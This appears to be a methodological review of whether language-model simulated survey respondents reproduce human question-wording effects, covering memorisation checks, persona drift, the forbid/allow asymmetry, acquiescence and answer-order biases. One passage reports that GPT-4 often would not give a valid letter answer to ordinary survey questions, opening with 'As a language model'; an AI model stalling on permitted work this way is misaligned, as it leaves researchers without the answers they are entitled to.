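Researchers have two kinds of test for whether a model recalls a published study. *CogGym* shows models the anonymised materials of 175 experiments from 59 papers and asks them to name the paper, its authors and its year. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gives a model the reference and the claim and asks for the size of the effect. It flags the study as possibly contaminated if the answer is within 0.05 of the published Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. For a wording pair, a researcher could show the model both versions and ask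 what percentage of respondents said yes to each.

Neither test is conclusive. A model can come close to the published figure by guessing, and one that can't name the paper may still have learned which version people prefer. Paraphrasing the question doesn't solve the problem either. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which looked for memorised benchmark questions, concluded that rewording helps against word-for-word recall, but that detecting more diffuse memory requires new material. A model's memory of a well-known wording effect is probably diffuse, since its training data will include many different descriptions of the effect.

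*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends checking the training data directly when they are public. For commercial models, it suggests using human data published after the model's stated training cutoff, but warns that outsiders can't always verify that date. Ashwini Ashokkumar and co-authors used experiments that had not been published. The safest option is to record the model's predictions before any human answers exist.

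Bafna and colleagues did this with the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of the city and the surrounding county. They built 1,271 simulated respondents, each from one real person's demographic profile and 258 answers from the 2025 survey. They then had GPT-4.1 answer, as each respondent, the 22 questions the team had designated as new in the 2026 survey. They registered the predictions and the analysis on 8 July 2026, before interviewing began. The survey then collected answers from 1,161 people.

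Of the 22 questions, nine had never appeared in the survey, three had appeared with other answer scales, and ten had been in the 2024 survey. The team ranked the questions by average answer and compared that ranking with the one GPT-4.1 had predicted. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.71. Without the ten questions from 2024 it was 0.80, so memory of the earlier results doesn't seem to explain the success. For the variance of the answers, meaning how much people disagree, the correlation was only 0.31 and missed the registered threshold for significance. Two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.98 on the averages and 0.92 on the variances, so noise in the human data explains very little of why GPT-4.1's correlations were below 1.

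Bafna and colleagues tested new questions, not paired wordings, and leave "the effects of alternative wordings" to future work. The model's success at ranking the questions is little evidence that it can predict those effects. The human averages ran from 0.09 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even fairly rough predictions could rank many of the questions correctly. The median error was 0.06, about the size of Pew's seven-point effect on assisted dying. Equal errors on both versions of a question would cancel, but the study doesn't show whether the model's errors would be equal.

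A survey team could easily use the design for new questions. It would write two versions of each question, run both through the same personas, and register the predicted difference before interviewing anyone. It would then assign respondents to versions at random, separately for each question. The team would need to keep earlier answers to either version out of the personas, since the model would probably copy them. It could register its placebo changes and paraphrases along with the predictions.

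Sample size would be the main difficulty. With 1,161 respondents, each version would get about 580, and the 95% margin on a single wording effect would be roughly plus or minus 6 points. The survey could detect a 14-point effect but would often miss a 4-point one. It would also need many pairs, because even with 22 questions, the 95% interval for the Baltimore correlation of 0.71 ran from 0.34 to 0.90. The team should register the raw simulated answers along with the summary figures. In Baltimore, a coding error discarded valid answers to four questions, and the correlation was 0.62 with the figures as first registered. The researchers had kept the original answers, so they could correct the error without running the model again.

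### When a new wording changes who is answering

All these checks assume that a persona stands for the same person under both wordings. This is true in a human experiment, because reading a question doesn't change the reader's age or upbringing. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that it isn't true of simulated people. A persona specifies only a few traits, and the model infers the rest from the whole prompt, including the text that the experimenter varies. For example, a model simulating a 30-year-old man may answer as a serious athlete if a health coach uses technical language, but as someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms.

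Let $L$ be the traits in the persona, $X$ the traits it leaves out, $A$ the text shown and $Y$ the answer. The average simulated answer is then

$$E[Y \mid A=a, L] = \sum_x E[Y \mid A=a, X=x, L]\; P(X=x \mid A=a, L).$$

In a randomised human experiment, the last term is $P(X=x \mid L)$ for both texts, because people are assigned to the texts at random. In a simulation, this term can depend on $a$, because models learn from text in which people's traits affect both what they read and what they say. The wording of a question is therefore a clue to who is likely to be answering it.

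A change in wording can shift a simulated group's answers even if no individual would change their answer, because it can change which kind of person the model answers as. Suppose 80% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats say yes to either version of a question, and the persona doesn't mention party. If the model answers as a Republican 60% of the time for version A and 40% for version B, and as a Democrat otherwise, the simulated group says yes 64% of the time to A and 56% to B. The 8-point difference comes entirely from the change in party mix.

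Lin and colleagues tested for this with 100 personas, each specifying only the age and sex of a Pew survey respondent. In each run, the persona was shown one of two leading statements about illegal immigration before answering. One cited national security, strain on public resources and the rule of law. The other stressed immigrants' contribution to the economy. The main question was whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high or low priority for the federal government. In separate branches of the conversation, the researchers asked about things that the statement shouldn't change, including the persona's race, citizenship, party and ideology. They ran each persona 30 times per statement on each of six models, with fewer runs for Gemini 3 Flash.

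The answers to these control questions differed substantially between the two statements, most of all in Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model. The paper acknowledges that chance makes some difference inevitable. Two sets of 30 answers to an evenly split yes-or-no question differ by about 10 percentage points on average. Some control questions are also weaker than others. One asked about the priority of terrorism, which real people might well rate higher after reading a sentence about national security. A change in the persona's race is much harder to dismiss, because reading a statement can't change a real person's race.

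The experiment had no human comparison, and a leading statement is a bigger intervention than a change of verb, so we can't infer from it how much drift an ordinary rewording causes. I expect this to vary a good deal. "Commit suicide" and "end their lives" probably appear in texts by rather different people, whereas a typing error is weaker evidence of the writer's politics. A researcher can check by asking for the persona's unstated traits in a separate branch after each version of the question, and comparing the shift with the shift a placebo produces.

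The source of a simulated effect matters even to someone who only wants to forecast a poll. If 8 points of a 14-point simulated effect come from drift and 6 from a reaction to the wording, the match with a 14-point human effect is a coincidence, and there is no reason to expect a match on the next question.

Lin and colleagues propose adding details to the persona so that the model has less to infer. After each statement, the model answers further questions about the simulated person. The researchers pool the answers from both statements, pick one at random, and write it into the persona for both arms. They then restart the experiment without the earlier conversation, and repeat the process until the control answers are similar enough. They began with region, income, education and marital status, then added religion, and finished with 20 questions closely related to immigration, such as whether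 the person believes the borders are secure.

In the survey experiment, the differences on the control questions fell over the rounds, though for several models they rose while the researchers were adding the standard demographic traits and fell once they added religion and the targeted questions. The estimated effect of the statements also changed in the early rounds and then settled, as one would expect if drift had been distorting it. Lin and colleagues don't claim to have removed all the bias, and they warn that each added trait can narrow the simulated population. Adding traits could also weaken wording effects, because the people who react most to wording tend to have mixed feelings, and a persona that already has a firm view on border security may have none.

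*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) makes a similar argument about prices. When the prompt gave a higher price for a product, GPT-4o-mini also gave a higher estimate of what the customer had paid last time. Adding detail to the prompt can make the simulation less accurate. As the personas grew from 14 traits to 30, the error against human purchase decisions fell and then rose again. When the prompt included a competitor's price, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, a rule that real shoppers follow far less consistently.

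They prefer to tell the model about the experiment. Their revised prompt explains that the price was drawn at random and that the customer sees only one price. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's average error in purchase probability from 0.53 to 0.40, and every other GPT model they tested improved by between 1% and more than 60%. But the revised prompt also changes the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behaviour, so the improvement may not come from the information about randomisation alone. The method is also awkward for wording tests, because a prompt which reveals that researchers are comparing "forbid" with "not allow" makes it easy for the model to repeat the textbook result.

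## "Forbid" versus "not allow"

Donald Rugg published the textbook result in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1941. He asked half of his sample "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and the other half the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, a more recent set of experiments on the two verbs, reports that 75% of Rugg's first group opposed allowing such speeches, but only 54% of the second favoured forbidding them. Refusing to allow a speech amounts to forbidding it, so the two figures should have been about the same.

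Survey researchers call this the forbid/allow asymmetry. In *Forbid Or Allow?*, a column from her time as director of surveys at CBS News, Frankovic lists repeat tests by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser in the 1970s, by Hans Hippler and Norbert Schwarz in West Germany, and by Bregje Holleman in the Netherlands. Her figures from the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running American study, show how much the gap depends on the subject.

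| Question | Would not allow | Would forbid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches against democracy (Rugg, 1941) | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Marriage between black and white people (1989) | 32% | 19% | 13 points |
| A speech by an admitted communist (1989) | 35% | 34% | 1 point |

In New Zealand, also in 1989, 13% agreed that the law should allow speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that the law should forbid them. The gap is 18 points, this time between the permissive answers.

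Holleman (1999), in *Wording Effects in Survey Research*, pooled all the forbid/allow experiments since 1940. The asymmetry held across questions and experiments, and it was quite large on average but varied greatly in size. Some of the variation was related to the complexity of the issue in combination with how the question was written. Holleman took this as a sign that attitude strength matters. That might explain the result for the communist speaker, since many Americans had probably made up their minds about communists by 1989.

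Wording effects can also fade. Early in the Iraq war, CBS News found that more people thought the war was worth its costs when the question mentioned removing Saddam Hussein than when it mentioned "the result of the war". Frankovic reports little or no difference in later polls, and she suspected that Rugg's experiment might also come out differently if repeated. But Richard Klein and co-authors found the asymmetry again when they included Rugg's question in the 2014 Many Labs project, which repeated 13 published effects in dozens of samples.

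### Why people say no to both

Rugg thought that "forbid" makes "the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent" (quoted from his paper in Macmillan's textbook figure *It Depends How You Ask*). If so, the verb works like an issue frame, because it brings to mind a consideration that "allow" makes less obvious.

Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing*, proposed instead that the asymmetry comes from people who don't much care about the issue. Such people don't want to forbid the thing or endorse allowing it, so they say no to whichever question they get. A postal survey of 720 adults in a German industrial city, with a response rate of 87%, produced answers consistent with this. In all, the paper reports four experiments with 1,008 German adults.

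Rugg's figures show how many such people it would take to produce the whole effect. If nobody says yes to both questions and the two halves of the sample are alike, then 54% oppose the speeches under either wording, 25% accept them under either wording, and the remaining 21% say no to both questions.

The same numbers can also arise if people's threshold for saying yes differs between the two questions. If opposition to the speeches is spread evenly from 0 to 10, everyone above 2.5 might refuse to allow them, while only people above 4.6 are willing to forbid them. The people in between answer no to both questions. They needn't be indifferent, only too mildly opposed to support a ban.

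Holleman (2006), in *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'*, argues that "forbid" and "allow" questions measure the same attitude equally well, but that people translate that attitude into different answers. The usual explanation is that "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" both sound extreme, so people with moderate views avoid them. Ten experiments on what the answers mean to people only partly supported this explanation. Answers to "allow" questions also had less definite meanings than answers to "forbid" questions. For example, someone who says no to allowing a speech might want a law against it, or might just be unwilling to approve of it.

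Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, studied how long people take to answer paired questions about medical and ethical issues. They suggest that a "forbid" answer has to meet a higher threshold because people look for extra arguments before committing to a ban.

If so, the verb could change people's thinking as well as their answers. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports some evidence for this from three experiments with 655 participants, who read arguments for and against genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. When the question was about forbidding, they judged the two sides' arguments more evenly, and their attitudes changed more. But these participants had read arguments. In an ordinary poll, where people just answer a single-sentence question, a difference in thresholds seems to me the better-supported explanation.

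Typical personas don't show which people are indifferent to a speech or only mildly opposed to it. If a model gives every persona a firm view, each one will answer the two questions consistently and the asymmetry will disappear, even if the model handles both verbs correctly.

### The first large test on models

Tjuatja and colleagues ran the first large test of whether language models show this asymmetry. It didn't use personas, so the models weren't answering as members of a group.

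The researchers started from opinion questions in Pew's American Trends Panel, a regular survey of American adults. They built 2,578 pairs of questions, 40 of which tested forbidding against allowing. To make these 40, they searched the Pew questions for "allow" and close synonyms such as "acceptable", then rewrote each one by hand. Another 699 pairs tested agree-disagree wording and changes to the answer options. The remaining 1,839 pairs were placebos, in which the second version was the original question with typing errors.

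The researchers tested nine models from 2023. Six were the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The others were Solar, a version of the largest Llama 2 model further trained to follow instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The researchers sampled single tokens from each model at a temperature of 1 until they had 50 valid letter answers to each version of a question. Letting models reason before answering made little difference.

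They had also wanted to include GPT-4, but it gave a valid letter only about 21 times in 50, and for nearly a quarter of the questions it never gave one. Its replies tended to begin with phrases like "As a language model".

The researchers scored each forbid/allow pair by subtracting the share of "a" answers to the reworded question from the share of "b" answers to the original. With "yes" as "a" and "no" as "b", the score is the share who would not allow something minus the share who would forbid it. Rugg's respondents would score 75 − 54 = +21, so a positive score means that a model shifts in the same direction as they did. The table gives each model's average score over the 40 pairs, in percentage points, next to the average shifts that typing errors caused on the same questions. An asterisk marks a result that differs significantly from zero at the 5% level.

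| Model | Forbid/allow score | Some letters replaced | Two letters swapped per word | Middle letters scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | −60.4* | −5.4* | −7.7* | −10.3* |
| Llama 2 13B, base | −55.1* | −9.1* | −7.6* | −5.7* |
| Llama 2 70B, base | −42.2* | −6.2* | +0.4 | +2.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | −7.1 | −18.7* | −16.2* | −24.6* |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | −7.3 | −16.0* | −16.2* | −23.5* |
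| Llama 2 70B, chat | +4.0 | −4.8 | −1.0 | −16.0* |
| Solar | +6.8 | −3.0 | −8.1* | −8.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +25.3* | −12.0* | −7.0 | −23.2* |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | +8.6 | −4.5 | +4.1 | −10.1 |

(The paper's main text and its appendix give opposite definitions of the last two kinds of typing error. The table follows the main text, because its printed examples fit.)

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo shifted significantly in the human direction. The three base models shifted strongly the other way, and the other five had scores too close to zero to be significant. Tjuatja and colleagues concluded from this and their other tests that language models generally don't react to question wording as people do, and that base models react more to wording changes than the chat models made from them.

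GPT-3.5 Turbo's sensitivity to typing errors weakens its forbid/allow result. Scrambling the middle letters of words moved its answers by 23 points, almost as much as changing "allow" to "forbid" did. In both smaller chat models, every kind of typing error shifted answers more than the rewording did. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was the only model whose answers to these questions didn't change significantly with typing errors, and its forbid/allow score wasn't significant either.

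Scrambling a word's letters is a drastic change to use as a control in this test. In one of the paper's examples, "allowed" becomes "aewolld". A person can usually work that out from the rest of the sentence, but a language model receives an unfamiliar series of tokens in place of the key verb. Replacing a few letters is a milder change, but it still moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers by 12 points.

Typing errors had similar effects on the other questions in the study. In 27 cases, one kind of error significantly affected both a base model and its chat version on the same question set. Across these cases, the chat version shifted by 68% more on average, and it shifted more in 21 of them. The largest base model was the steadiest of the nine. According to the paper's text, typing errors moved it significantly on three of the five question sets, but the full table of results shows a significant shift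 only on the forbid/allow set.

### What the score measures

A score of −60 looks like a strong reaction to the verb in the wrong direction, but a model could get that score without reading the verb. Let $A_{\text{allow}}$ and $A_{\text{forbid}}$ be the percentages of "a" answers to the two versions. If a question has only two options, everyone who doesn't choose "a" chooses "b", so the score is

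$$S = (100 - A_{\text{allow}}) - A_{\text{forbid}} = 100 - 2\bar{A},$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the average percentage of "a" answers over the two versions. A model that always answers "a" scores −100, and one that always answers "b" scores +100. A model that tosses a coin scores 0, as does a model that understands both questions and answers them consistently. Tjuatja and colleagues don't discuss this; it is an inference from their formula.

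On this reading of the scores, the three base models chose "a" about 80%, 78% and 71% of the time. The two smaller chat models chose it about 54% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 37%. A preference for one letter, regardless of the question, could alone produce any of these scores.

The placebo test can't rule this out, because it compares the share of one answer before and after the typing errors. A constant lean towards "a" cancels out in that comparison but counts twice in the forbid/allow score. A base model that nearly always chose "a" would have a very negative forbid/allow score and small placebo shifts, which is what the table shows for all three.

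Two other results support this explanation. On the agree-disagree pairs, where the score compares "a" with "a", the same base models scored only between −12 and +7. On the forbid/allow pairs, their scores were furthest from zero on the questions where their answers were least divided, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.74. A lean towards one answer would cause that pattern, since a model that chooses "a" 95% of the time on a question scores −90 and one that chooses it 55% of the time scores −10. Neither result is proof, because a model could lean towards the word "yes" instead of the letter. It would then agree both to allow things and to forbid them, the opposite of what indifferent people do. Running each question again with "no" listed first would show whether the lean is towards the letter or the word.

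The base models also rarely produced a usable answer. Llama 2 7B needed about 7,000 attempts, on average, to produce 50 valid letters, a success rate below 1%. The rate was also below 1% for the 13B model and about 2% for the 70B model. Aher and colleagues, by contrast, adjust their prompts until the permitted answers have nearly all of the probability. When these answers have only 1% of it, a small quirk in how the model continues the text "Answer:" can determine which letter it produces most often.

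I therefore wouldn't treat the base models' scores as a reversal of the human effect. The comparison between base and chat models has the same problem. If the share of "a" answers fell from 80% to 54%, the score would move from −60 to about −7. Further training could cause that fall by weakening a model's preference for the letter "a", without changing how it responds to "forbid".

Scores near zero are also hard to interpret because averages from only 40 pairs are imprecise. The 95% ranges, calculated from the published p-values, are about −2 to 19 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, −4 to 18 for Solar and −9 to 17 for the largest chat model. Any of these three models could have an average asymmetry as large as the 13 points in the American marriage question. For the smallest chat model, the range is about −23 to 9, and the scores of individual pairs must have had a standard deviation of nearly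 50 points. Its average of −7 could therefore result from large shifts in opposite directions on different questions.

### What the question pairs change

Tjuatja and colleagues' printed example for this test changes much more than a verb. The original asks whether voting is "a privilege that comes with responsibilities" and can be limited if citizens don't meet some requirements. The reworded version asks whether voting is a basic right of all adult citizens, which nobody should be able to forbid. Neither version uses the word "allow." A person could well react to this change in content, from a privilege to a right.

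The direction of the answers also differs, because a yes to the reworded question here is a vote against a ban, whereas a yes to Rugg's "forbid" question was a vote for one. According to Hippler and Schwarz, people fairly readily endorse the idea that something should "not be forbidden". They might therefore say yes to the reworded question more often than they say no to the original. Since the score subtracts those yeses, human respondents could score below zero on this pair.

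One example doesn't show what the other 39 pairs are like. The search for "allow" and its synonyms should have found questions where "allowed" can become "forbidden" with no other change, such as a Pew question, printed elsewhere in the paper, on whether private citizens "should be allowed to pilot drones" near people's homes. The researchers have released the full dataset, so anyone can count the pairs that differ only in the verb and recalculate the scores for those.

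There is no human figure to compare the scores with, either, because Pew's respondents answered only the original questions, not the reworded ones. The researchers assumed that the direction of the human effect would carry over from earlier experiments. That's reasonable for an average over many questions, given Holleman's meta-analysis, but she also found that the size of the effect varied hugely, and the question about a communist speaker produced almost no effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo's +25 is close to Rugg's +21, but the two numbers come from different questions, so they can't be used to calculate an effect ratio.

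### A version with personas

The 1989 General Social Survey questions would test a simulated group better than Rugg's. They come from one country and one year, and the wording effect among human respondents was 13 points on the marriage question but only 1 point on the communist speaker question. A model that had only learned that people avoid the word "forbid" would probably produce a gap on both questions. An accurate simulation would produce a clear gap on marriage and almost none on the communist speaker. The personas would need to describe Americans of 1989, and the researcher would still have to check whether the model has memorized the published figures.

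Balancing the order of the options would not remove a preference for the word "no", which would look exactly like the human effect. One way to detect it is to add a pair of opposites without "forbid" in it, for example by asking whether such a speech should be legal and whether it should be illegal. If the simulated group says no to both of those just as often, the verb "forbid" isn't what causes the gap. (People might do the same, so the control pair would need human answers too.)

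Researchers could also use personas to test Hippler and Schwarz's explanation within the simulation, by telling some personas that they have no strong feelings about the issue and giving the rest a firm view for or against. If the model represents the human process they describe, nearly all of the asymmetry should come from the indifferent personas. If the asymmetry is equally large among personas with firm views, the model is applying a rule about the word "forbid" to everyone.

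## Agree-disagree statements and the order and number of answer options

A pollster can shift people's answers just by changing the answer format. People answer differently when they are asked whether they agree with a statement instead of choosing between two, when the options are reordered, and when a middle option is added or removed. Language models also react to these changes, though often for reasons that don't apply to people.

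### Agreeing with statements

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites survey researcher Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect is around 10%. One explanation is that people would rather not contradict whoever wrote the questionnaire.

In a split-ballot experiment, a pollster can measure it by asking one half whether the country has become more united and the other half whether it has become more divided. If a fraction $c$ of people say yes to either question, and a fraction $p$ of the rest think the country is more united, the two shares of yes answers add up to

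$$[c + (1-c)p] + [c + (1-c)(1-p)] = 1 + c.$$

If 10% of respondents say yes to both a question and its reverse ($c$ = 10%) and the others split evenly, 55% say yes to each question. The two shares add up to 110%, and the extra 10% is due to acquiescence.

Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models, without personas, for acquiescence using 176 pairs of questions. They took Pew questions with two options and turned the first option into a yes-or-no question. For example, a choice between "more united" and "more divided" becomes "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now…". They measured acquiescence as the rise in the share of answers that favour the first option.

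The table gives these scores in percentage points, next to the scores from two tests of the answer options. Positive scores are in the human direction, and an asterisk marks scores that differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The last row shows the scores calculated for an imaginary respondent who picks every answer at random.

| Model | Asked to agree | Middle option removed | "Don't know" added |
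|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | +1.9* | +1.1 | +4.3* |
| Llama 2 13B, base | −11.9* | −3.5* | +4.1* |
| Llama 2 70B, base | +7.3* | +12.2* | +2.4* |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | +1.1 | +20.1* | −1.3 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | +1.9 | +21.3* | −0.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | +11.1* | +26.5* | +1.6* |
| Solar | +18.5* | +17.5* | +1.9* |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +5.5* | +25.0* | −11.9* |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | +6.5* | +2.0 | +0.1 |
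| Random answers | 0 | +10 | +3.3 |

In these scores, six of the nine models shifted significantly towards agreement, so it is too sweeping to say that language models show no human-like acquiescence. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, cites earlier work for that claim. The best evidence of a shift comes from the three largest Llama-based models (Llama 2 70B, its chat version and Solar), because typing errors in the same questions had no significant effect on their answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's shift of 5.5 points is much weaker evidence, because typing errors moved its answers by between 12 and 29 points.

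The question pairs are a weaker point because "Wouldn't you agree" signals which answer the speaker expects, as well as stating a view. Braun objects that a "yes" to such a question is ambiguous and that this negative phrasing also changes human answers. Solar's 18.5-point shift could therefore be a reaction to a leading question, and people might also shift by more than 10 points on these pairs.

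Braun ran a larger test on five newer chat models. He used 7,595 short legal texts, each with a question with two possible answers, such as whether a contract clause is valid or void. The texts came from nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. He asked each model every question in five forms: a neutral choice between the two answers, a plain yes-or-no question, "Do you agree that…", "Don't you agree that…" and "Do you disagree that…". He used no personas, and the questions have right answers, so the experiment tests answering habits and has little to do with opinion.

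The English results, converted to percentages, show how often each model gave the first answer or said yes to it.

| Model | Neutral choice | Plain yes/no | "Do you agree" | "Don't you agree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 75% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 47% |

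The yes-or-no columns are lower than the neutral one for every model, whereas acquiescence would make them higher. Braun concludes that the models lean towards "no" in English, but he found no clear pattern in German or Polish. In German, the plain yes-or-no question raised the share of second answers from 41% to 95% in Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it from 83% to 63% in GPT-4o.

The neutral version is a doubtful baseline, though. It always listed the answers in the same order, and Llama 3.1 8B chose the first one for 86% of the English texts. In the two largest English tasks, which supply about three-quarters of those texts, the first answer was correct only about half the time. Some of the extra noes therefore corrected the model's overuse of the first answer. Braun reports that correct noes often increased more than incorrect ones.

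The three yes-or-no columns are easier to compare with each other, because a fixed preference for the word "no" would affect all of them. The share of yeses rises in all five models from the plain question to "Do you agree" to "Don't you agree", by 5 to 16 points in total. So the wording did shift the models' answers somewhat toward agreement, though from a starting point well below the neutral version. Braun tried only one phrasing of each form per task, so the result might not hold for other phrasings.

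He also claims that models favour "no" even where it signals agreement, as it does after "Do you disagree that…". The published figures don't show whether this is true. A "no" to that question is equivalent to the first answer in the neutral version, but the results table measures the increase in noes against the number of second answers. If the table's labels are taken at face value, four of the five models showed acquiescence, because their shares of "yes" to the "agree" and "disagree" questions added up to between 120% and 130%. GPT-4o's total was 98%.

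The labels may be wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, the appendix lists 1,480 answers that meet the paper's definition of "no" on just three English tasks, while the main table has 1,390 on all seven. If the labels are swapped, three models lean towards "no" and two towards "yes". Neither reading shows a general preference for "no". Braun has published the responses, so a recount would show which reading is right.

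### First on paper, last on the telephone

Krosnick argues that order effects arise because many people satisfice, or settle for an acceptable answer instead of searching for the best one. Someone reading a printed list starts at the top and may stop at the first option that seems good enough, so early options are chosen more often. A telephone respondent has little time to consider each option before the interviewer reads the next, and remembers the last ones best, which favors the later options. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of simulated demographic groups, describes order effects in humans as generally modest.

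A faithful simulation would therefore have to lean one way for a web survey and the other way for a telephone poll.

Tjuatja and colleagues reversed the options of 271 questions, but readers can't tell from the paper whether the models favored the beginning or the end of the list. The scores run from −11 to +46. Each is the share of "d" answers to the reversed question minus the share of "a" answers to the original. Reversing the list turns option "a" into "d", so a positive score should mean that the model chose an option more often when it came last. Yet the paper treats positive scores as the human preference for the beginning. Its appendix also says that the researchers converted answers to the reversed question back to the original order. In that case "a" and "d" stand for different options, and the subtraction doesn't isolate an order effect.

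Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) report a later, clearer experiment in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*. They asked nine chat models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. They made ten kinds of change, including reversed options, typing errors, paraphrases and an added plea not to refuse. Each model answered each version 25 times without a persona, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews.

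All nine models leaned towards the last option. When the researchers moved the first option to the end of the list, every model chose it more often, and Llama 3.1 8B chose one such option more than 20 times as often. The ratio alone doesn't give the change in percentage points, since a 20-fold rise could be from 1% to 20% or from 4% to 80%.

The tendency to choose the last option may have been a tendency to choose the highest number. In the paper's main description, the numbers stay in place while the options move, so the last option always has the highest number. (In an appendix example, the numbers move with the options.) Larger models were more consistent. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave exactly the same distribution of answers before and after a change on more than half of the questions, compared with fewer than 5% for the smallest Llama. Part of that consistency comes from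 the measure, because a model that gives the same answer all 25 times is much more likely to reproduce its distribution exactly than a model whose answers vary.

### Preferring the letter "A"

In 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the letter from the place. They gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau, and read off the probability of each answer letter. For a question with $k$ options, they defined a model's A-bias as

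$$P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k},$$

where $P(\text{A})$ is the average probability of the letter "A" over all possible orders of the options. A model that responds only to content scores zero, because every option spends an equal share of the orders next to the "A". All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in the small ones.

The paper illustrates this with a question on whether "this person" has given birth in the past 12 months. With "yes" as option A, the model assigns a probability of 0.82 to A and 0.11 to B, so yes gets 88% once other text is excluded. With "no" as option A, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.15, so yes gets 16%. A researcher who used only one order would therefore report that either most people or few people had recently given birth. Averaging the two orders does not solve the problem, because it gives 52% and most people in the real survey answer no.

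In a further experiment on smaller open models, the researchers shuffled the answer letters and their positions separately, so that a list could begin with B. Both affected the models' answers, but the letter had the larger effect. The researchers suspected that the models favored "A" because many English sentences begin with that word. Even more begin with "I", so they replaced "B" with "I", and the small models then preferred "I". Labels such as R, S and N somewhat weakened the preference for particular letters, but position then had a larger effect.

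When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over all answer orders, base models' answers were almost evenly spread across the options, whatever the question. Chat models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even spread than to the census figures. GPT-4 matched the census best, but its answers were closer to the census figures than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions. As a result, a model appears to "represent" whichever group is most evenly divided. They found the same pattern in opinion surveys, including the Pew panel and the World Values Survey.

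The prompts in these tests didn't describe a person, so a question about "this person" gave the models little to go on. The models also filled in the whole census questionnaire, with their earlier answers included in each new prompt, which is closer to using a persona. A simple classifier could still tell these simulated respondents from real ones more than 90% of the time.

Rupprecht and colleagues' models favoured the end of the list, whereas a preference for "A" favours the beginning when options are lettered in the usual order. The difference might come from the labels, which were numbers in one study and letters in the other, or from the models, since more than half of those in the census study were base models. Either way, knowing that a simulated group is made up of language models is not enough to predict which end of the list it will favour.

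### What an irrelevant lean does to a simulated group

Personas don't seem to remove the effect of option order. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* simulated groups in two ways, with personas in the prompt and with OpinionGPT, a set of models fine-tuned to answer like particular groups. It reversed the answer scale for a random half of the answers. The average normalised answer changed by about 0.20, and every subgroup leaned towards later options. Because the lean appeared with both methods, the paper attributes it to Phi-3-mini, the small model both methods use, rather than to the personas.

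If satisficing causes the lean in people, it should be strongest among those who care least about the question or find it hardest. There is no reason to expect a lean that comes from the underlying model to follow that pattern. It might match the average order effect in a telephone poll but appear among the wrong simulated respondents. It would also stop matching if the pollster moved the survey to the web, where the human effect tends to reverse but the prompt may not change.

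The effect on other wording tests is less obvious. Suppose a lean towards one place or label decides a fraction $\lambda$ of a simulated group's answers, and in the remaining answers a share $p$ say yes because of the content. If "yes" is in the favoured place, the group's share of yeses is $(1-\lambda)p + \lambda$. If it isn't, the share is $(1-\lambda)p$. Balancing the order gives the average, $(1-\lambda)p + \lambda/2$. For two wordings with content shares $p_A$ and $p_B$, the simulated wording effect is

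$$D_M = (1-\lambda)(p_A - p_B)$$

with or without balancing.

If $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the content shares are 62% and 48%, the balanced figures are 57.2% and 48.8%. The effect shrinks from 14 points to 8.4, an effect ratio of 0.6. Balancing stops the lean from favouring "yes", but it pulls both figures towards 50% and doesn't correct the shrinkage. A researcher who saw only the balanced results could easily conclude that the simulated people react too weakly to wording, when the problem is that two-fifths of the answers don't depend on the question's content.

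The difference between the two orders is an estimate of $\lambda$, so in principle a researcher can divide by $1-\lambda$ to undo the shrinkage. This assumes that the lean is equally strong under both wordings. If one wording is harder to follow, more of its answers may come from the lean, which would make the correction wrong. The correction also recovers only what the model would have answered without the lean. In the birth question, the two orders gave 88% and 16%, so $\lambda$ is 0.72, and 57% of the answers that depend on content are yes, which is still absurd.

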